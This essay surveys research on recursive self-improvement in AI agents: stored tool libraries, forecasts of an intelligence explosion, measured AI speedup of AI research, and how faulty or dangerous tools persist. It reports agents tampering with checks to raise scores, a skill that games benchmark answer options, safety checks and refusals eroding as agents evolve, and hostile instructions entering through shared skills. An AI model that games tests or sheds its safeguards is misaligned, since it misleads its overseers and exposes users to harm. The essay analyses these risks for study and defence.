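| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.6 | 94.8 |

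The first model inherited nothing, so its row shows only the effect of using the memory during a single run. Afterwards the advantage fell from 3.5 points to 1.6 and then to −0.8. This is weak evidence of a decline, because the last two models had little room to improve and each figure comes from one run.

A Carnegie Mellon master's thesis, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (Hu, 2026), tested a similar idea with a prompt optimizer, a model that updates an agent's written advice after each task. Hu gave the optimizer a lasting memory of its own to see whether it could learn from one task to the next. Hu tried two versions on AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve everyday apps, and neither reliably beat the same method without the memory. With a smaller model, the optimizer with a memory wrote much longer advice and the agent did worse.

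The optimizer with a memory therefore did not pass. AppWorld may have made success difficult. Its tasks are related and reuse the same apps, so advice stored for the agent already captures much of what there is to learn. The agent also saw each task only once, whereas Self-Improvement Memory records how each chosen edit performed on a whole set of tasks. An optimizer cannot learn much from its edits if it cannot tell which ones worked. Flaws in a benchmark can also make its scores misleading. Hu examined 74 tasks that agents often failed in Toolathlon, a harder benchmark, and found problems with the benchmark in all 74. Only 35 also showed clear evidence of a mistake by the agent.

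RSEA (Recursive Self-Evolving Agent) rewrites the text of its own strategy, skills and playbook. To guard against unreliable edits, it keeps a new version only if it does no worse on held-out tasks. It succeeded on 69.3% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 64.6% for the basic agent, and it never did significantly worse than the basic agent on any of four benchmarks. Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method with no such check, did slightly better on ALFWorld, at 70.7%, but scored 0.14 on a shopping benchmark where the basic agent scored 0.43.

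RSEA does not pass the test for recursion, because its experiments compare agents on their tasks, not on how well they improve themselves. Its rule protects an agent from getting worse, which is valuable in a system that may run for a long time, but an agent could follow the rule forever without getting better at writing the next version.

Training an improver can change it more than any of these stores of text. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to propose changes to how other language models are built and trained. They tried its proposals on training tasks it had not seen and measured how much better the resulting models predicted text, in thousandths of a bit per byte. Before training, the average proposal made predictions worse by 7.9. Adding 300 records of past experiments to the untrained model's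 prompt turned this into a gain of 4.0, while training the model produced a gain of 17.1.

### What deserves to be called recursive

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, September 2026), a survey of the field, finds that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. It does not find that existing studies establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. The main constraints it identifies are the quality of feedback, interactions between updates and the need for independent validation. The experiments above fit this conclusion. Their successes cover one step, and they come from a written history of edits or from a system that also trains its model, not from a library of executable tools.

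*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement more broadly, as a process in which an AI system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the changes, and uses the revised system for later work and further improvement. Under this definition, any agent that edits its own harness and keeps using the edited version could qualify, even if it has not become better at improving itself. On a generous reading, the librarian's agent could also qualify when it saves a parser.

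One argument for this usage is that programmers call a process recursive when it applies to its own output, as a loop does when it edits an agent and then edits the edited agent. Such loops can also be very useful with a fixed improver. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, describe a system that revises an agent's memory and skills while the model, the program that proposes revisions and the rule for accepting them all stay the same. The system raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success on simulated customer-service tasks from 58.3% to 76.1%. They call the loop recursive but "bounded". The strict test also takes a lot of computation. AIDE² needed six long runs, and the results were still unclear.

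The objection to the broad definition is that it leaves out the property that makes the subject important. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* itself attributes the appeal of recursive self-improvement to the possibility that one improvement makes a system better at producing the next. If the part of a loop that produces improvements stays fixed, the loop may lack that property no matter how much the agent improves, so calling it recursive gives no reason to expect larger gains from later rounds than from earlier ones.

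## The argument from stored tools to an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in the abilities of AI systems, in which each system helps create a better one. Stored tools could contribute by helping an agent improve itself while its model's weights stay fixed, or by helping researchers train stronger models. In most long experiments, agents with fixed weights have improved more slowly over time. The evidence that AI speeds up AI research is stronger, but almost none of it concerns stored tools.

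### Good, Engelbart and the 2008 debate

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Yudkowsky later suggested that the process could start from a "seed AI", a system that can produce an improved version of itself.

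Good's argument begins with a machine that is already better than people at design, while the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart began with much less capable machines. In a 1962 report, he proposed using computers to build tools that would help their makers build better tools. He led a team that pursued this plan for years, and in 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals hypertext, email, video conferencing and the first mouse the audience had seen.

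The economist Robin Hanson asked in November 2008 why Engelbart's plan had not produced runaway improvement. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects his blog posts and Yudkowsky's replies. Hanson says that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. Tools can aid each other in a cycle, in which A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. When the cycle is short and the help is strong, the whole set can improve quickly. Hanson thought that such bursts of improvement usually end soon, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

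Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that keeps its improved tools to itself and uses them to build better ones, until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Engelbart came closer to this plan than anyone Hanson knew of, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The team's tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson thought this was because a good tool requires thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He then asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to succeed where UberTool would fail.

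Yudkowsky's answer was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's own output becomes a resource for it or changes its structure. He thought recursivity and the accumulation of early advantages explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. He titled a later post "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs would accumulate advantages faster than human tool teams.

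An agent with a tool library resembles Engelbart's team in that its library grows while the model's weights stay fixed, just as the team's tools improved while its members' brains stayed the same. But an agent can adopt a new tool in seconds, and thousands of copies can share one library. Those copies might supply the many small insights that Hanson considered necessary, though they would be a poor substitute for a community if they all overlooked the same things.

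### The argument in five premises

Applied to stored tools, the argument needs all five of the following premises.

1. Agents write useful tools.

Agents also write many bad tools, as Kaliyev and Maryanskyy found with agents based on a small model. But in the Live-SWE-agent study, four other models all solved more software issues when they could write tools, so the premise that agents can write useful tools is well supported for capable models.

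2. Tools that an agent keeps raise its later performance.

On varied mathematics problems, LEGO-Prover and TroVE had little or no advantage over simpler methods with the same budget. On SEAR's robot tasks, where an agent must grasp objects repeatedly, libraries helped several models. The premise seems true where the work is repetitive and doubtful elsewhere.

3. The gains spread to new tasks and other models.

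SEAR's robot programs succeeded much less often in a new simulator, but GPT-5.6-sol did better with a library that Claude Opus 5 had written than without one. For an intelligence explosion, gains would only need to carry over to the work of improving AI. None of the robot or mathematics experiments tested whether they do.

4. The gains make the agent better at producing further improvements.

No experiment has shown this for executable tools alone. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that researchers have run very few direct tests. The defender can also point out that SelfSearch's agents wrote tools for editing their own code, although those agents' small advantage could be due to chance.

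5. Returns do not shrink fast enough to stop the loop.

Most long runs level off early, and MetaRSI's gains shrank each round even when the system could revise its own improvement policy. Some of this may happen because agents have little left to learn from a benchmark, in which case harder tasks would allow further gains. That explanation is compatible with the premise but isn't evidence for it.

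Agents can write, keep and share useful tools for years without starting an intelligence explosion, just as ordinary software accumulates and spreads. The argument depends on the two claims with the least evidence, that stored tools make agents better at making further improvements and that the returns from those improvements shrink slowly.

### How returns add up

Suppose an agent improves in rounds, and each gain is q times the one before. If the first gain is g, the total after n rounds is

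g × (1 − q^n) / (1 − q)

for any q other than 1. When q is below 1, the total approaches g / (1 − q) but never reaches it. If the first gain is 10 points and q is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total approaches 20. When q is 1, the agent gains 10 points every round. When q is above 1, each gain is larger than the last until something else limits the process.

| q | Gain in round 10 | Total after 10 rounds | Limit of the total |
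|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 65.1 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 1.1 | 23.6 | 159.4 | None |

These points must be on a scale with no maximum. On a benchmark scored out of 100, gains must eventually shrink even if the agent's ability keeps growing. For example, going from 90 to 95 halves the number of failures but adds fewer points than going from 40 to 50. Shrinking benchmark gains are therefore only weak evidence that q is below 1. The cost of completing a fixed set of tasks might be a better measure, because it can halve many times.

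The value of q depends on how much each gain helps the improver and how much harder the next gain is to find. Suppose each gain is 30% harder to find than the last. If the improver never changes, q is 1/1.3, or about 0.77, and the total approaches 43 points. If each gain also makes the improver 20% more productive, q rises to 1.2/1.3, or about 0.92, and the total approaches 130 points. The gains still shrink, even though the improver gets better every round. If each gain were only 10% harder to find, with the same 20% increase in productivity, q would be 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09, and the gains would grow. A modest difference in how quickly gains get harder to find can therefore decide whether they shrink or grow, and the studies of tool libraries have not measured that rate.

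Progress can also speed up and still have a limit. If q is 0.9 and each round takes half as long as the last, the gain per day rises by a factor of 1.8 every round, but the total never exceeds 100 points. Evidence that progress is accelerating is therefore not enough to show how far it will go.

In practice q is unlikely to stay constant. With fixed weights, one limit is the model's ability to think of the right tool, write it and recognize when to use it. A library can spare the model much of this work when it reuses a tool, but not when it needs a new one. In SEAR's new simulator, for example, Claude Opus 5 could recombine routines that already worked but almost always failed when a task needed a new one.

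Poor feedback can stop an agent's improvement well before the model reaches its limit. An agent cannot keep the better of two tools if it cannot tell which is better, and its mistakes can cause later ones. More rounds would only have produced more false successes for the SEAR agent with the faulty success detector.

Testing also takes computation and time. Suppose an agent spends one hour writing tools and four hours testing them in each round. Even if it learned to write them instantly, each round would still take four hours instead of five, so it would work only 1.25 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speedup when only part of a process becomes faster:

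overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is how many times faster it has become. If 80% of the work becomes ten times as fast, the whole becomes about 3.6 times as fast. It can never become more than five times as fast while the other 20% stays the same.

### A closed route and an open route

On the closed route, the model's weights never change. The agent writes tools, uses them to write better tools, and improves only through its harness. Any model presumably has a best harness that fits in the available memory and time, so the gains must end somewhere. That limit could be very high, since a model that can write and run programs can in principle carry out any computation its computer allows. The practical difficulty is finding the right programs. The experiments in which gains level off are evidence about this search,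 not about the limit.

On the open route, tools help produce a stronger model. For example, an agent might write and save a program that detects failing training runs. Researchers use the program to run more experiments, find a better training method and train a new model. The new model then writes better research tools than the old one could. In the notation of the first section, f changes, so this is not a fixed-weight improvement.

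Tools could also improve training data. Salvaggio describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of text that led to correct answers. A stored tool could be the program that checks the answers. It would then affect every model trained with it, so an error in the tool could become part of a model's weights.

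On the open route, the tools do not have to make the agent better at writing tools, because the stronger model can do that. This route also avoids the limit set by a fixed model. But an AI company could follow it without a tool library, by having agents write new code for every experiment. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research therefore makes an intelligence explosion more likely, but does not necessarily mean that stored tools would matter more to it.

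### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because line counts don't measure quality. In a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

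Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, argues that eight times as much code means researchers produce more than twice as much overall, if the code is as good and concise as before. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree. Staff surveys are also hard to interpret. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 and judged that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the sample size, the wording and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

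A test with a fixed goal avoids some of these problems. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4×. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52× figure alone.

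To study Anthropic's overall progress, a small METR team spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a detailed account of the results, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

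The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From October 2025, the score grew at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations METR considered for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

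METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as it stood in October 2026. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and one employee named hiring as the biggest cause. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

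Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Anthropic itself was unsure how large the speedup was. In August it said publicly that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of 2, but a private version of the same report called a higher factor plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models may already have crossed its early warning threshold in July, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

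### From faster research to forecasts

If AI doubles the overall rate of progress, it must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from more training computation and partly from better algorithms, and researchers directly speed up only the algorithms. Suppose each normally contributes half of the growth. To double the total while training computation grows as before, the contribution from algorithms must rise from 0.5 to 1.5 times the original total, a factor of 3. If algorithms normally contribute two thirds, the factor is 2.5.

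Better algorithms in turn require both labor and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(labor × experiment computation)

With the same computation, researchers would have to work nine times as fast to triple the rate of discovery. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speedup, Cotra puts the range at 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labor, perhaps 10 times the original amount. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, so their rough agreement with the estimate of 10 is only weak support for it.

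The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's assessment to revise its predictions. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in the group's most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 was below 4%.

All the forecasters in the group now think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

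They used several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. Extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7 estimate, gives a median of February 2027, or a later date if they also assume a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026. Most of these methods depend on data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The straight-line forecast does not require q to exceed 1, so AI could overtake human researchers through steady progress, whether or not an intelligence explosion followed.

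### How much of the evidence concerns stored tools

Anthropic's article mentions that employees have built exploratory tools they would not otherwise have made, and that the company has more new ideas and tools than it can pursue. It does not measure whether anyone, human or AI, reuses those tools. METR's estimate compares the company's progress in two periods, which mixes any benefit from stored tools with the effects of stronger models, new staff and different ways of working. The AI Futures Project builds on that estimate and other broad measures, so it cannot separate these effects either.

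*My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from early 2026, estimates that the speedup of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic had risen from about 1.4 to 1.6 times since the start of the year. It attributes the increase to more capable models, better tooling and people learning to use both. The estimate does not separate these causes, and "tooling" can include software that people wrote.

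Cotra's model gives a rough estimate of what one stored tool could contribute. Suppose a tool eliminates a chore that takes up 10% of researchers' time. They can then do 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as much work. The rate of discovery grows with the square root of the work done, so it rises by about 5.4%. If algorithms account for half of overall progress, that progress speeds up by about 2.7%. This would be a large gain from a single program, but tools would have to eliminate 90% of researchers' work to make them ten times as fast. Scripts for recurring chores are unlikely to achieve that without a model that can do the remaining work.

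Researchers could measure the contribution of stored tools directly. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script that trains a model further. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This experiment tested the effect of a better model. To test the effect of stored tools, researchers could give all participants the same model and give only half of them a library of tools from earlier research.

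### The case for computation as the bottleneck

Andrew O'Shei, who teaches programming, objects in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (2026) that forecasts of an explosion assume progress depends mainly on how quickly people can write code and prepare experiments. Faster engineers can do this work in hours instead of days, but they still need time on a computing cluster, electricity and clean data to test an idea. Speeding up the labor therefore moves the delay to the hardware and to checking the results. On this view, a library of research tools would mostly lengthen the queue for the same computers.

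Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem. Its engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and it accepts that chip production or electricity supply could eventually limit progress. It considers a stall unlikely because progress has not yet slowed on any capability it measures.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that computation may already explain a large part of the speedup. Ruling out faster growth in training compute does not rule out faster growth in the computation used for experiments. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, a sensible company will give them more computation to test the ideas with. Tadepalli uses a model in which

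software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research computation^0.45

If AI multiplies labor by some factor and the company multiplies research computation by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the combined effect and computation for 45%. Multiplying METR's guess of 80% by labor's 55% share puts AI's direct contribution at about 44% of the acceleration.

This calculation assumes that Anthropic expanded its research computation in step with labor. If extra computation was expensive or hard to get, the company would have expanded it less, and AI's share would be larger. One could also credit AI with the whole effect, since the company would not have wanted so much more computation without it. For an intelligence explosion, though, it matters more that half of the process would need more chips every time the other half sped up, and chips take longer to make than programs. Anthropic's *Measurements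 for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies divide their computation, which would help settle the dispute.

METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent progress from accelerating further, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Lorica adds that this conclusion covers the next year. A company that can keep buying hardware for a year might still run short of computing power later. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's conclusion.

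Tools can also save computation. Suppose 40% of training experiments fail, and a stored program stops each failing one a tenth of the way through. This saves 36% of the computation, so researchers can run 1.56 times as many experiments on the same hardware. In Cotra's model, this would raise the rate of discovery by 25%, far more than the tool that eliminates a tenth of researchers' work. The bottleneck objection is therefore weakest against tools that save computation. But a company can remove a given inefficiency only once, and researchers probably stop many failing runs already.

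### Whether AI can supply its own judgment

Eryk Salvaggio, a critic writing in Tech Policy Press, doubts that faster progress on benchmarks leads to recursive self-improvement. Most benchmark problems have answers that a program can check, and companies train models on this kind of problem. Salvaggio accepts that the resulting gains in coding and mathematics are real, but it doesn't follow that models are improving at the other skills that self-improvement requires, such as deciding which question is worth asking.

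Salvaggio compares a closed loop of self-improvement to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. Each pass amplifies what is already there until only noise remains. Running many agents on the same model does not solve this problem, because they tend to choose similar tasks and approaches. The loop needs varied input and a way to identify which changes are better. Salvaggio therefore asks what the "self" in self-improvement includes. If people supply the goals, tests and corrections, they are part of the system that is improving.

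Salvaggio also cites an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents designed and ran their own studies without seeing the papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could do the engineering but failed badly at the research. They kept pursuing approaches that had obviously failed and made poor use of feedback.

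An example from Anthropic points the other way. In April 2026, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between a poor result and the best possible one in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computation, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. This is consistent with Salvaggio's argument, because it suggests that agents may do excellent research once someone has decided how to score the answers.

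Anthropic's evidence about research judgment is also mixed. The company took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen an unproductive direction and had its models suggest a next step. A model acting as judge rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

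The company's main reply is that AI does not need great judgment to speed up research, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. People can choose the direction while AI does the rest. This is a good reply to the claim that AI cannot accelerate research, but the company concedes that people remain in the loop. By Amdahl's law, the part they do then limits the overall speedup.

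The microphone comparison fits the closed route better than the open one. An agent that writes its own tools, tests and notes can come to depend on its own mistakes, as SEAR's agent did with its faulty detector. On the open route, researchers outside the loop train a new model and measure what it can do. Their measurements can be narrow or misleading, but they provide new information that an agent cannot get just by adding tools to its library.

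## Errors and dangerous tools that persist in a library

A faulty tool can repeat its error whenever an agent calls it, while a wrong answer usually does damage only once. The tool can also spread the error to other agents and serve as a template for new tools. The risk is manageable in principle because people can read, test and delete stored code, but many agent systems lack the records and checks needed to remove faulty tools reliably.

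### How an error spreads

Suppose the librarian's parser returns a book's cataloging year instead of its publication year. Only one report is wrong if the agent deletes the parser after using it once, but if the agent keeps it for 200 reports, all 200 may be wrong. Comparing the reports would not reveal the mistake, because they would all be wrong in the same way. The agent may also copy the parser's code into a new tool that picks out books old enough to need special storage. The error then remains in the new tool even if someone deletes the parser.

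*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how harm passes from written skills to later ones. Over five rounds of 50 command-line tasks, an agent wrote new skills with its existing ones in view, and every new skill was added to the library. The agent's success rate rose from 48% with 35 skills to 62% with 105, then fell to 50% with 179. Deleting eight skills identified as harmful recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 percentage points lost. Deleting those eight and the later skills written with them in view recovered 6.7. One of the eight, about the version-control program git, had already led to two others, and the agent still failed four of seven git tasks after the original was deleted.

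Shang and colleagues overstate the damage by calling it irreversible, because anyone who had kept a copy of the third-round library could have restored it and lost only what the agent learned later. The estimates are also rough, since 1.7 points is two or three successes in 150 attempts.

Some errors appear only when a different model uses the library. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), a written skill developed with the small model Qwen3.5-9B cut GPT-5.6-sol's score on a question-answering benchmark from 62.0 to 13.6. The skill led GPT-5.6-sol to fill the answer field with a worksheet of extracted facts. A later revision step did not correct this because the output format was still valid.

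### Insecure code that agents reuse

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied harm that arises as an agent changes itself, which they call misevolution. Their main test of stored tools had 25 cases, each based on a known type of software vulnerability. An agent first did a harmless task for which it might write and save a tool, such as unpacking an archive. It then received a similar task in which carelessness could do damage, such as unpacking a tampered archive. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the agent handled the second task safely.

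Agents acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases across eight models, from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The stored tool was insecure in 34.5% of cases. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, typically by leaving out a check. Scanning the tools' code would therefore miss almost half of the failures. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names, phone numbers and other listed details from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records, where the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

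These results do not show how much of the danger comes from storing tools, because the comparison did not include agents that wrote new code for the second task. New code might have had the same flaws. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the one with the lowest unsafe rate was also the judge.

Shao and colleagues also made before-and-after comparisons, but of other parts of the harness. A coding agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code at first, and 54.4% after it had saved written strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. Telling it to treat these strategies as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%. In another test, an automatic search for a better coding workflow reduced refusals from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow made three attempts at each request and tended to choose the most detailed, which could also be the most harmful.

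### Tools and skills from other people

Agents can also add other people's code to their libraries. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, making 371 samples, and had agents turn them into tools. None of the six models tested refused more than 7.28% of the samples. An instruction to look for unsafe code raised the refusal rate to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so almost a third of the samples would still have entered the library.

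Shared written skills are also risky because an agent is supposed to follow them, so it may trust a hostile instruction in a skill more than the same words on a web page. Li cites research in which skill files became a trusted channel for such instructions in personal assistants with broad access to their users' computers.

Some registries where people share skills publish security reviews. Snyk's audit of *simmer-judge-board* (2026), a skill for judging work, rated it medium risk because it tells agents to search the web and use what they find, which exposes them to untrusted content. ClawHub reviewed a skill that has models judge one another's answers anonymously but, contrary to its description, gives the agent in charge the key to the models' identities. Neither review reports malice, and two examples are too few to show how common malicious skills are.

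### Judges that miss failures

Many systems remove tools that often fail, which works only if the system notices the failures. In *The Blind Curator*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of a judge that tends to pass bad work. They added errors to a reliable automatic score for a report-writing task and cross-checked the results on code generation. The system still removed bad skills when the errors were random in both directions. When errors that let failures pass exceeded a certain rate, it no longer did so, and no amount of further data helped.

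A simple rule shows why such a threshold exists. Suppose a library removes any tool with a recorded success rate below 50%. If a tool's true success rate is q, and the judge passes a share a of its failures but never fails a success, the recorded rate is

q + a(1 − q)

A tool that works 20% of the time has a recorded success rate of 50% if the judge marks 37.5% of its failures as successes and makes no other errors. If the judge marks a larger share of failures as successes, more data makes the library more likely to keep the bad tool. If the judge instead got 37.5% of both successes and failures wrong, the recorded rate would be 42.5%, and the library would still remove the tool.

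This breakdown is hard to detect. In the experiments, overall quality fell only where the false passes also limited the writing of new skills. Elsewhere, quality held steady even though the system had stopped removing bad skills. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend planting known defects before deployment and counting how many the judge passes.

Error rates vary between judges. In *EvoSpatial* (2026), a paper on an agent for spatial reasoning, the judge accepted 6% of unsupported uses of generated tools and 9% of unsupported uses of skills. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) argues that a judge can evaluate answers only as well as it can solve the task itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) says that model judges rate tidy, conventional code too highly and miss faults that appear only when the code runs.

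Randomized experiments can also reduce a system's reliance on judges. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) used them to decide which entries to cut from agents' written playbooks. Average success over nine settings was 59.7% with experiments and 51.8% with the better of two judging methods, even though the researchers had tuned the judging methods on the evaluation tasks. The experimental method did not score higher in every setting.

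### Safeguards that slow an agent down

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that ordinary selection may remove safety tools from a library without any attack. Checks on inputs and permissions take time and sometimes block an action that would have completed the task, so a library that ranks tools by speed and success will favor tools without these checks. Lin and colleagues did not follow a library over time to see whether its safeguards disappeared.

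The Self-Improving Coding Agent's scoring formula rewards speed as well as success, which could create strong pressure to remove safety checks. A check that adds 30 seconds to every task lowers the score by 0.025, as much as a drop of five percentage points in the success rate. If the check prevents a rare disaster that never occurs in the test tasks, its only effect on the score is this penalty. Agents may also interfere with a check directly to raise their scores, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did.

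Rewriting can remove safeguards too. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), a model rewrote skills for 30 rounds without feedback on how well they worked. The rewrites were more likely to drop content that the model would not have supplied by itself. A local rule, such as never exporting borrowers' addresses, is probably this kind of content.

### Harmless tools in harmful combinations

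Suppose the librarian's agent has one tool that lists overdue loans with borrowers' names and another that posts tables on the library's public website. Each is useful and passes its own tests, but by using them together the agent can publish what people have been reading. Lin and colleagues give a similar example of a tool that reads files and a tool that sends email.

Testing every combination of tools soon becomes impractical. Yunjue Agent's library of 97 tools, which is small for this field, contains 4,656 pairs and 147,440 sets of three. A limit on the whole agent can cover combinations that nobody has tested. For example, the harness could block all publishing in any session in which the agent has opened borrower records. Separate limits on each tool would not block this combination, because the agent is allowed to use both tools.

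### Can a library only gain capabilities?

Lin and colleagues argue more broadly that agents gain capabilities and almost never give them up, a pattern they call the capability ratchet. On their account, a dangerous tool that proves useful stays in the library permanently and can combine with later tools. They cite two open-source agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, neither of which could revoke a learned capability or restore an earlier version of it.

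Not every tool library keeps everything added to it. TroVE deletes functions it rarely uses, and the system in *SkillFlow* kept only 11 of about 63 skills. Developers also have a practical reason to delete entries. In *Library Drift*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues attribute poor retrieval and stalled performance to libraries that grow without removing entries that fail.

The claim that dangerous tools persist is more plausible when the tools are also effective, because most deletion rules remove unused or unsuccessful tools. The system in *SkillMentor* (2026), for instance, removes a skill when fewer than 5% of its uses succeed. That rule would never remove a tool that does its job well but leaks private data.

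Deleting a bad tool may not be enough. Copies may exist in other libraries, and later tools may contain its code. Other programs may depend on it, which gives people a reason to leave it in place. Deletion also cannot undo a data leak or the training of a model on the tool's output. The agent can also write the same tool again, because its weights have not changed and a similar task may prompt the same mistake. Whoever maintains the library therefore needs to record which tools were removed and why, and check new tools against that record.

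### Why readable code is easier to correct

A model's weights are harder to repair than a tool library. Shao and colleagues found that a model became less safe after training on tasks it had set itself. Additional safety training raised its rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level. A developer can restore the old weights, but this discards everything the model has learned since, because no one can delete a single bad lesson from the weights. A programmer can read a stored tool's code, see which lines changed, rerun its tests and remove only that tool.

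Reading a skill can also reveal problems that test scores hide. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* describes a written skill that, like the LiveMath skill that always answered "A", exploited that benchmark's answer options. It included a rule for picking a recurring option that is correct whenever it appears. On held-out questions, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose from 11.2% to 71.5% on the 53 with the option and fell from 52.7% to 43.7% on the other 71. Overall accuracy rose from about 35% to 56%, so someone judging by the test score alone would have favored the skill, while anyone who read the rule could have seen that it had nothing to do with mathematics.

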